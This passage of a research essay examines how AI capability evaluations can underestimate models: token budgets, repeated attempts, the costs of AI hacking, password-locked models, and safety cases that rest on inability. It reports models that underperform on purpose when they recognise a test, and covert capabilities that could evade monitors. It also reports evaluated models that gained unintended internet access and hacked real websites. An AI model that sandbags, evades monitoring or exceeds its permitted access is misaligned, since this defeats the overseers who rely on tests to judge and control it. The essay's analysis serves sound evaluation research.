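Here y is the score in percentage points and "cap" is the largest budget tested. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, converts the growth into points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as having leveled off if g was below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

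By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving longer.

A model can stop improving with more tokens at any level of performance. Two of the five models tested on "The Last Ones" leveled off before 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

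A plateau can also result from the test's design. When the model received no feedback, more than 90% of the attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because it kept submitting the same answer, even though it had tokens left. A scaffold that pushed the model toward new approaches might have made scores rise again. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

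### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them all on one long attempt (the inner loop described earlier) or on ten fresh attempts of a million tokens each (the outer loop). If a task takes about 4 million tokens to solve, all ten short attempts will fail. But suppose the task takes only 200,000 tokens, and the model picks the right approach one time in ten and otherwise sticks with a wrong one. A single attempt then has a 10% chance of success, however long it lasts, while ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful attempts at the same task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so a batch of short attempts is unlikely to include one that solves a long task early.

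McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On two benchmarks where the model only has to write an answer, splitting the budget ten ways raised the success rate from 50% to 78% (HealthBench) and from 42% to 61% (Humanity's Last Exam). On benchmarks where the model works step by step with tools, it added only 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget passed 23 million tokens.

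Newer models benefited less from being restarted. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

But long attempts eventually become less productive. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten equally good attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating an eleventh. All four systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but their gains eventually slowed so much that starting again would have been a better use of the tokens. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the budget among attempts can therefore underestimate a model even with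 plenty of tokens.

### Does feedback inflate the gains?

On most of the benchmarks, a larger budget raised scores by about the same amount whether or not the scaffold marked each answer. Scores on FrontierMath rose 11.9 points with marking and 11.4 without, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose 0.3 either way. The gains without marking may seem more realistic, since a person who already had the right answer wouldn't need the model.

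Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception, at 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so they got no new information between answers unless the scaffold marked an answer wrong. On FrontierMath and the programming benchmarks, they could run code and use the results, which probably made the feedback less important.

The results without feedback are also generous because they count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct, even though a user wouldn't know which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

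For hacking, this objection is weaker because the target provides feedback. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested how much feedback helps, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. When the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the success rate stayed at around 80% for choosing the best of several independent solutions, but rose from 58% to 93% for revising a solution after feedback. The experiment was small and used one older model, but AISI also finds that gains from larger budgets appear strongest where agents can check their work.

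*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that heavier token use did not lead to higher success rates on programming tasks. This is compatible with the gains from larger budgets. Attempts often use many tokens because the task is hard or the agent is confused, and those attempts often fail. Raising the limit helps only the attempts that would have succeeded with more time.

### Why long tasks are cut off first

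In its March 2026 study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. The models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

Small budgets have an even larger effect on a model's time horizon, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, taking for each the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. Across both sets, the number of tokens followed a power law:

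tokens needed ∝ (human working time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

With these exponents, a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task, though these figures rise faster than the power law implies. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, which excludes tasks that no agent solved.

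A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, while leaving the model enough tokens for a full attempt at short ones. AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the best models' estimated time horizon for hacking, at 80% reliability, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain, because in May AISI's longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, it is an extrapolation.

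AISI knew that its 2.5 million token limit understated what models could do. It kept the limit to make results comparable over time, and because recent models solve so many of its tasks without a limit that it can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit in place, and all six once AISI removed it.

Some people object that a result that takes so many tokens isn't a real improvement in the model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent may use more tokens. It may be doing a longer job, much as a person would charge for more hours, or it may be using more tokens for the same job. Much of the extra token use in AISI's tests seems to come from longer jobs, since even the successful attempts at long tasks that used the fewest tokens still used many.

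### Why newer models gain more

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one.

Older models gained little from a large budget. In METR's March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, most models stopped improving far below their token limits. AISI says that earlier models lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures, so a larger budget mostly added expense. Since November 2025, AISI has found models that can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow.

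*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that how much a reasoning model benefits from extra computing depends on its training. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have benefited only up to the maximum amount of computing they used per task in training. If such a model had trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, a million tokens would not have helped it more than 100,000. Some recent models keep improving well past their training maximum, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know how much computing the developers used on each training task.

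McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Token savings on the tasks they could solve were less consistent, appearing in four of six benchmarks. Newer models clearly gained more from each extra token on hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, is more skeptical in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. It found that performance plateaued in every period of model releases, with no consistent trend in the gain per token. But it also found that the budget at which models stop improving has grown over time, so a limit that was generous for an old model may be far too low for a new one.

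### When tokens get cheaper

The right budget for a safety test depends on whom the tester is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues note that the upper end of the curve shows what well-funded actors could achieve, and the lower end shows what people with little money could. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that companies' safety frameworks also account for realistic use of large budgets.

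Irregular suggests measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose $1 attempts at a break-in always fail, $5 attempts succeed one time in four, and $20 attempts succeed one time in three. The cost per success is $20 with the middle budget and $60 with the largest. A criminal with many possible targets would choose the middle budget. A government trying to break into one particular network might pay for the largest, so a tester who stopped at the budget with the lowest cost per success would underestimate what the government could do.

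These costs are often low. In AISI's March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because it takes many tasks and repeated attempts, but an attacker may need only one success.

Falling prices can make a capability affordable without any change in the model. An attack that takes a billion tokens costs $1,000 at $1 per million tokens, but $100 if the price falls to $0.10. An attacker with $100 can then carry out an attack that was too expensive on release day, even though the model m in C(m, r, t) is the same. Before dismissing the attack as too costly, a developer would have needed to forecast prices as well as capabilities.

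The price of the best models doesn't always fall, however. According to Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Claude Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, whose best attempt at "The Last Ones" had cost about $80. A more efficient model can still make an attack cheaper by using fewer tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, assuming equal token prices, successful attempts with that model cost substantially less than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That saving comes from a new model, whereas a lower token price would also make existing models more dangerous.

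By December 2026, even a difficult simulated attack was cheap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at about $50. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real attack might therefore cost much more, but even ten times as much would be only $500.

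## Can an evaluator know how much a test has missed?

When a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, testers know that more tokens would raise it further. They have no such warning about gains from a scaffold that nobody has written yet. If a model fails despite a good scaffold, a large budget and some fine-tuning, testers still have to decide whether it lacks the ability or they used the wrong method.

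### Why a failure proves less than a success

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. Breaking into a network shows that a model can do it, but when a model fails, nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the most out of it. One of their examples is the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests.

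Part of the uncertainty is ordinary chance. Suppose a model fails in all of n independent attempts. The highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After 10 failures p could be as high as 26%, and after 100 failures about 3%. The same equation implies that if p is that high, an attacker who also makes n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker who can try 1,000 times has less than a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

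More attempts reduce this kind of uncertainty, but only for the setup the tester used. They don't show what would happen with a different scaffold.

A failure is still some evidence of inability. How much depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test, π, and on the chance s that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. By Bayes' rule,

P(ability | failure) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

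| Chance that the test would reveal the ability (s) | Chance that the model has it after failing, if π was 50% | The same, if π was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

If a model is as likely as not to have an ability, a weak test that fails to find it hardly changes those odds. A developer who reports only that its testers failed to make a model do something therefore leaves out a number the reader needs, s. Barnett and Thiergart would reply that nobody knows s. Nobody can calculate it, but evaluators can gather evidence about both s and π, and any reasonable expectation that a model can't do something has to rest on that evidence.

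Evaluators can learn about π by testing the separate skills that a task requires. A model that can't write a working exploit, or loses track of which machines it controls, is unlikely to take over a whole network. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may pick up a missing skill during the task, from the material in front of it, even if it narrowly failed every test of the separate skills. Falling far short on several necessary skills is therefore much better evidence that a model can't do the task than narrowly missing a pass mark.

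### Tests with a known answer

To estimate s, researchers can hide an ability in a model and see which methods recover it. In 2025, one team trained language models to perform as if they lacked certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The team then tried to recover those abilities without the password, as an evaluator would.

Some of the models had a simple password lock. The team made others harder to unlock with *circuit-breaking*, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce forbidden material. The researchers then compared several methods:

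- Few-shot prompting adds solved examples to the prompt.
- Prefilling supplies the first few words of the model's answer, so that the model continues from a cooperative opening.
- Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the signals inside the network while it runs.
- Fine-tuning trains the locked model further. In one version, the training only discouraged refusals.

Fine-tuning worked best. Example prompts and prefilled answers did moderately well, and activation steering failed. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, many methods recovered the hidden knowledge from the models with simple locks. Recovering it from the circuit-broken models was harder, but prompting still worked, and combining methods helped.

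On programming problems, only fine-tuning (including the version that targeted refusals) recovered the abilities of the circuit-broken models. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a program needs a long run of correct tokens. An evaluator who had tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have greatly overestimated how well it finds hidden programming skills.

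It isn't clear how closely these locked abilities resemble undiscovered ones. In both cases, the weights support a behavior that the model doesn't show by default. But a locked ability is complete, and a single obstacle blocks it. Many real gains came from giving the model something it lacked, such as a debugger, a clear statement of the aim or time to try again. A method that is good at removing locks might not have found those gains.

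The researchers also knew they were looking for a programming ability, because they had hidden it themselves, and they had correct solutions to programming problems on which to fine-tune the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on examples of an attack that no human has thought of. A known-answer test can only include abilities that someone already knows how to elicit, because researchers have to measure an ability before they hide it.

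(Models may also underperform on purpose when they recognize a test, and the locked models are probably a better imitation of that problem.)

These experiments are therefore most useful for rejecting methods. If activation steering can't recover an ability that is certainly there, an evaluator shouldn't rely on it. Fine-tuning passed and is the best of the methods tried, but its success rate on artificial locks probably overestimates s for a real evaluation. A company that reports a model's inability after prompting alone has even weaker evidence than one that also tried fine-tuning.

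### Can testers stand in for attackers?

An evaluator who is worried about misuse only needs to find what attackers would find, not everything the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as substituting a test team for the people who might misuse the model. If the team is at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers and can't get a dangerous result, the attackers probably can't either.

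Whether the substitution works then depends on how the testers compare with the attackers in labor and skill, which is much easier to judge than the model's ultimate limits. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists combined, and each member is likely to be more skilled. The EU Code of Practice similarly requires testers to match the relevant attackers' elicitation abilities.

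Barnett and Thiergart accept the argument in principle but doubt that current evaluations meet its conditions. Testers have to consider every route an attacker might take, and a team of security experts could overlook one that a disgruntled engineer at a water company would think of at once. Testers have the advantage of being able to fine-tune the model and use a version that never refuses, but attackers can do the same once a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

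The comparison is hardest for governments, since outsiders don't know how good a state's specialists are. Barnett and Thiergart observe that such specialists may have little use for a model less capable than they are. But a mediocre model could still be worth using if it let them carry out thousands of attacks at once.

A test can also miss methods published after it ends. A terrorist acting alone can wait for someone else to publish a better scaffold instead of inventing one. Redwood Research argues that the team of contractors stays competitive because it can read the same publications, but this is true only if the team is still testing when they appear. A team that finished in January could stand in for later attackers only by anticipating the work of everyone who publishes methods in the meantime, and Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't assemble a substitute for the whole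 machine-learning research community.

Suppose each person who experiments with a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a scaffold that makes it dangerous. A team of 100 testers would have about a 1% chance of finding one. If 50,000 people experiment independently over the following year, the chance that at least one of them finds it is more than 99%. Professional testers are surely better than the average hobbyist, but they would have to be hundreds of times better to match that probability, and people who work in one office tend to have similar ideas.

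The stand-in argument can therefore support a claim about C(m, r, t) when t is the date of the test and r describes a specific group of attackers. To extend it to later dates, a developer has to forecast the gains or repeat the tests. With an open-weight model, though, people can use a later test only to learn what to defend against.

### Was the ability there at release?

Suppose a user fine-tunes a released model and obtains a dangerous ability that the developer's testers had looked for and failed to find. The testers missed something only if the model had the ability before the fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning might have created it.

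Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to separate the two cases. They use "elicitation" more narrowly than most evaluators do, to mean making a model more likely to do what it could already do. They call training that lets the model do something it couldn't do before *capability creation*.

It is hard to say what a model "could already do", because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any text and so could in principle write a perfect exploit by luck. Li and Liu therefore consider only what a model can practically produce with a limited budget, which they call its *accessible support*. Some behaviors lie in "basins", where the model produces them reliably. Others lie in "tails", where they are rare but turn up if someone samples often enough. Others are behind "barriers", because they require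 a series of unlikely steps, long planning or tool use.

Their mathematics shows why a gain can look like creation when it isn't. A common kind of reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, it changes the probability of an answer y from p₀(y) to

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model back. For example, suppose a model solves a hacking task once in 1,000 attempts, and that success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of success by e⁵, or about 148, and the success rate rises to 13%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the success rate rises to 96%. The model goes from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding, although it could have solved the task from the start.

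Now suppose the task needs four steps in a row, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of completing all four starts at one in a trillion, and even the stronger training raises it to only about 2 in 100 million. Reaching this ability would require adding something, such as worked solutions, a tool or a search procedure that rewards progress at each step.

In the first case, the testers could have found the ability before release, because three thousand attempts with an automatic check would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. If they made ten attempts and reported that the model couldn't do the task, their report was wrong when they wrote it. In the second case, the report was correct, and the user later added what was missing. The developer might still be at fault for publishing weights that people could so easily improve, but the fault would be failing to foresee what others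 would do, and better testing of the original model wouldn't have prevented it.

The same type of training can fall into either case. Fine-tuning on examples can merely make a model more reliable, or it can pass on abilities from a stronger model that wrote the examples. Wei and colleagues trained a model on its own successful attempts at security puzzles, so it could already produce those solutions. The small models in *CyberForge* learned from a stronger model, so they could have gained new abilities, even though the most visible change was in their working habits.

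An investigator could test a disputed case by running the original weights many times on the tasks that the fine-tuned copy solves. If the original model solves them with resources that the testers could have used, it already had the ability. But Li and Liu stress that the boundaries depend on the model, the sampling method, the way of recognizing success and the computing budget, and they offer no single method of measuring them. An ability that appears once in a million attempts is in the tail for a government but out of reach for a student. So no one can say whether an ability was "there" at release until someone specifies the resources, and the same is true of whether a capability exceeded expectations.

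### Outdated and weakly elicited models in academic research

A court or regulator deciding what a careful developer should have expected may look at published research, but much of it describes weaker models than people were using at the time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026; first posted in May, revised in September) audits 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

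They measured each paper's distance from the frontier as the gap between the best model it tested and the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

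The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful in choosing models, so the smaller figure may not be more accurate for the other papers. By either figure, the typical paper tested a model well short of the best.

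The papers also give little detail about elicitation. Of the full-text papers that tested reasoning models, only 21% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may not realize that the study used a small model without tools or web search.

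Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. If nine features of a test each reduced a model's performance to 95% of its potential, and their effects were independent, the model would show 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its capability. At 90% each, it would show 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor present this as an illustration and warn that in real tests these features interact and can offset one another.

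Their audit shows that a published failure often comes from testing an old model in a weak set-up. It doesn't show that the papers reached false conclusions. The auditors reran none of the experiments, and a frontier model with good tools might have failed at some of the same tasks. They also used a language model to extract most of the data, largely from titles and abstracts. Still, a developer who cited such papers to prove that nobody could have expected a dangerous capability would have a poor argument, at least if its own staff were using better models with better tools.

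### When the case for safety rests on inability

Tests of the most advanced models may also be too easy to produce enough failures. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

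METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably on its own. It relied on other evidence: the results fitted the trend from earlier models, Anthropic supplied a little supporting information, and the model sometimes misread detailed instructions or focused on the wrong measures of success. In the terms used above, METR got a value for π from the trend, and the model's mistakes helped to lower it.

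For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, together with background trends. It ran only a few tests itself. This was a sensible use of limited time, and a developer knows things about its model that no outsider could discover in ten working days. But if Anthropic had under-elicited the model, its benchmark scores would have been too low, and METR would have had little chance of noticing. A trend can be too low for the same reason. If testers used poor scaffolds for every model in the series, the next model can be on trend and still be capable of much more than its score suggests.

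Judgments about overall risk also rely on the developer's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) was low for the models Anthropic had in July. Its first claim is that these models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". According to Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the supporting evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising what they do.

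Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

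Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The more important limitation is that the reviewers had no test results of their own to compare with Anthropic's, so any ability that Anthropic's testers had failed to elicit would have been missing from the reviewers' evidence too.

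A safety case that depends on a model's inability is more exposed to elicitation gaps than one that depends on safeguards or alignment. Suppose a company argues that its model won't sabotage the company's research because the model is aligned. A better scaffold would make the model more effective, but wouldn't in itself make it misaligned. If the company argues that monitors would catch any sabotage, a more capable model might evade some of them, but others might still work. But if the company argues that the model couldn't carry out the sabotage, a scaffold that enables it to do so defeats the whole argument, without any change to the weights.

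Misalignment also makes it harder to say whose resources matter. A test team can stand in for human attackers, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model might use its own abilities better than any evaluator has managed to. The company's engineers may unintentionally help it, since they have good reason to give it better tools, more memory and larger budgets for ordinary work. Each improvement may make an earlier test of the model's limits out of date.

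The first limitation Anthropic lists in its analysis is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, it also concedes that many of its other claims would then fail. He thinks Anthropic is probably right about covert capabilities for now, but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize. He also doubts that monitoring would make up for a mistake. In one set of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only when it went back through its records.

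One argument for METR's judgment is that inability is easier to check than good intentions. Evaluators can watch a model fail at a task, but they have no comparable way to observe what it would do in a situation they can't stage. An argument from inability can also be strong if the model is far from the danger threshold, since an ordinary elicitation gap wouldn't be large enough to matter.

That distance has probably been shrinking. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models of that time, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had limited capabilities. Anthropic's models have improved greatly since then. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time after seeing extensive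 private data. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating research. Automating research and hiding sabotage are different abilities, so the two reviews of the August report don't conflict. Still, an evaluator who relies on a model's limits needs a more accurate estimate of the elicitation gap as the model approaches those limits.

Some of the best evidence that a model lacks an ability becomes available only after release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied partly on later tests, which had shown no sign of such an ability, and on the lack of public reports of anyone using the model in that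 way. Many people using a model for months will search its abilities much more thoroughly than any test team could, although those who find a dangerous use may not disclose it. The most capable model in the August report has no such public record because Anthropic uses it only internally.

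## Can gains from better elicitation be forecast?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate later gains before seeing what the public does with it. It can estimate how much the next technique will help without knowing what the technique will be, much as insurers estimate next year's fire claims without knowing whose house will burn. Predicting the technique itself may be impossible, because anyone who could describe next year's best scaffold could build it today.

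Suppose outsiders raised the scores of six earlier models on the 100 hacking tasks by 3, 6, 10, 14, 22 and 35 points in the year after release. The average gain is 15 points, so the developer of a seventh model could expect about 15 and shouldn't be astonished by 35. This forecast is rough because six cases provide little information about rare, large gains and the new model may differ from the old ones. Researchers have developed more precise methods, but each covers only some of the ways a model can improve.

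### Predicting the reach of post-training

One approach is to look at what other people have achieved with models trained on a similar amount of computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with the benchmark scores of about 7,000 models, most of them open-weight. Models with the same training computation can have very different scores, because people fine-tune them in different ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a high quantile of the scores, which they call a capability boundary:

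q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation. The curve is S-shaped, rising from a floor of y₀ toward a ceiling of y₀ + L, and a and β determine where it rises and how steeply. The researchers fitted it to run close to the best models' scores, so that about 98% of models with a given amount of computation would score at or below it. To do this, they penalized the curve 0.98 for each point by which a model scored above it and 0.02 for each point by which a model scored below it.

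They didn't use the single best score because it tends to rise whenever more people try, even if methods haven't improved. It can also be a fluke. One small model scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. A gap that large may mean someone trained the model on the test questions.

At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary for MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, is 54%. If a developer's model used that much computation and scored 40%, the developer would have reason to think better post-training could raise the score by as much as 14 points. The model may never reach the boundary, though, because the estimate comes from many different base models.

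To test the method, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, ending in March 2025, and used each period's boundary to predict the next. On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share of new models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary kept moving upward on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The boundaries also held for most of a further 2,400 models released up to March 2026, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Lvl 5.

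These results are less reassuring for safety than they sound. An error of two percentage points could double the share of new models that exceed the boundary, from 2% to 4%. Even a perfect 98% boundary leaves out the most successful 2% of models, and a skilled attacker's model could be among them. The boundaries were also least stable on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, where the method would be most useful because post-training adds most to a base model's score on those two benchmarks.

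Changes over a few months can also add up. In a separate analysis based on model size, the score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data. It rose from 15% to 52% even on MMLU-Pro, one of the stable benchmarks. Part of the rise may come from training newer models of the same size on more text, which the main method would count as extra computation. Still, a boundary that holds from one quarter to the next isn't necessarily a good guide to the next three years.

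### From a small test to a large deployment

Some capabilities go unnoticed because they appear very rarely. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving usable instructions for a weapon each time someone asks. The probability that testers see this at least once in 1,000 queries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. The test will almost certainly find nothing. But in ten million queries after release, the expected number of dangerous answers is ten, and the chance of there being none is about 1 in 22,000. The model and the users' methods haven't changed at all.

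Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such events from a test in which they never happen. Instead of recording only whether a query succeeded, they measure its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will produce the behavior in response to that query. Some phrasings work much better than others, and in a large deployment much of the risk comes from the few that work best. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it approximately follows

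−log Q(n) = A · n^(−c)

They fit A and c to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to a larger n. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q by the same factor. In the following invented example, that factor is two thirds:

| Number of queries (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Probability for the most effective query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
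| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now long out of date. When they used 900 queries to predict how well the most effective of 90,000 would work, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of a thousand or more. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

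Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In this experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the most effective query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

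The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive. They also assume that the queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. If someone discovers a better way of asking and posts it online, that assumption fails. The method can therefore forecast what happens when more people use known techniques, but not the effect of a new technique.

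### Extending a token-budget curve

If a model's success rate is 40% with 10 million tokens and rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in its token budget, a straight-line forecast for 100 million tokens is 50%. That forecast is right only if the curve keeps rising at the same rate. The plateau test that McFadyen and colleagues use covers only the budgets they tried and doesn't predict results at larger ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, the curves for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 still counted as rising at 30 million tokens. Judging by the curves' shape, the researchers thought both would probably flatten soon afterward, which a straight-line forecast would miss.

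There is better evidence for forecasting the results of many separate attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how many problems a model would solve with up to 1,000 attempts at each, from about 1 to 100 sampled attempts per problem. The average success rate isn't enough for this. A model might succeed in 10% of its attempts on each of two sets of problems. If every problem in the first set has a 10% chance of success per attempt, the model will solve about 88% of them with 20 attempts at each. If the model always solves a tenth of the problems in the second set and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 10% with 20 attempts at each.

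Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how the success probability p varies from problem to problem. They describe it with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the parameters α and β that best explain the observed successes and failures. The expected share of problems solved in k attempts is then

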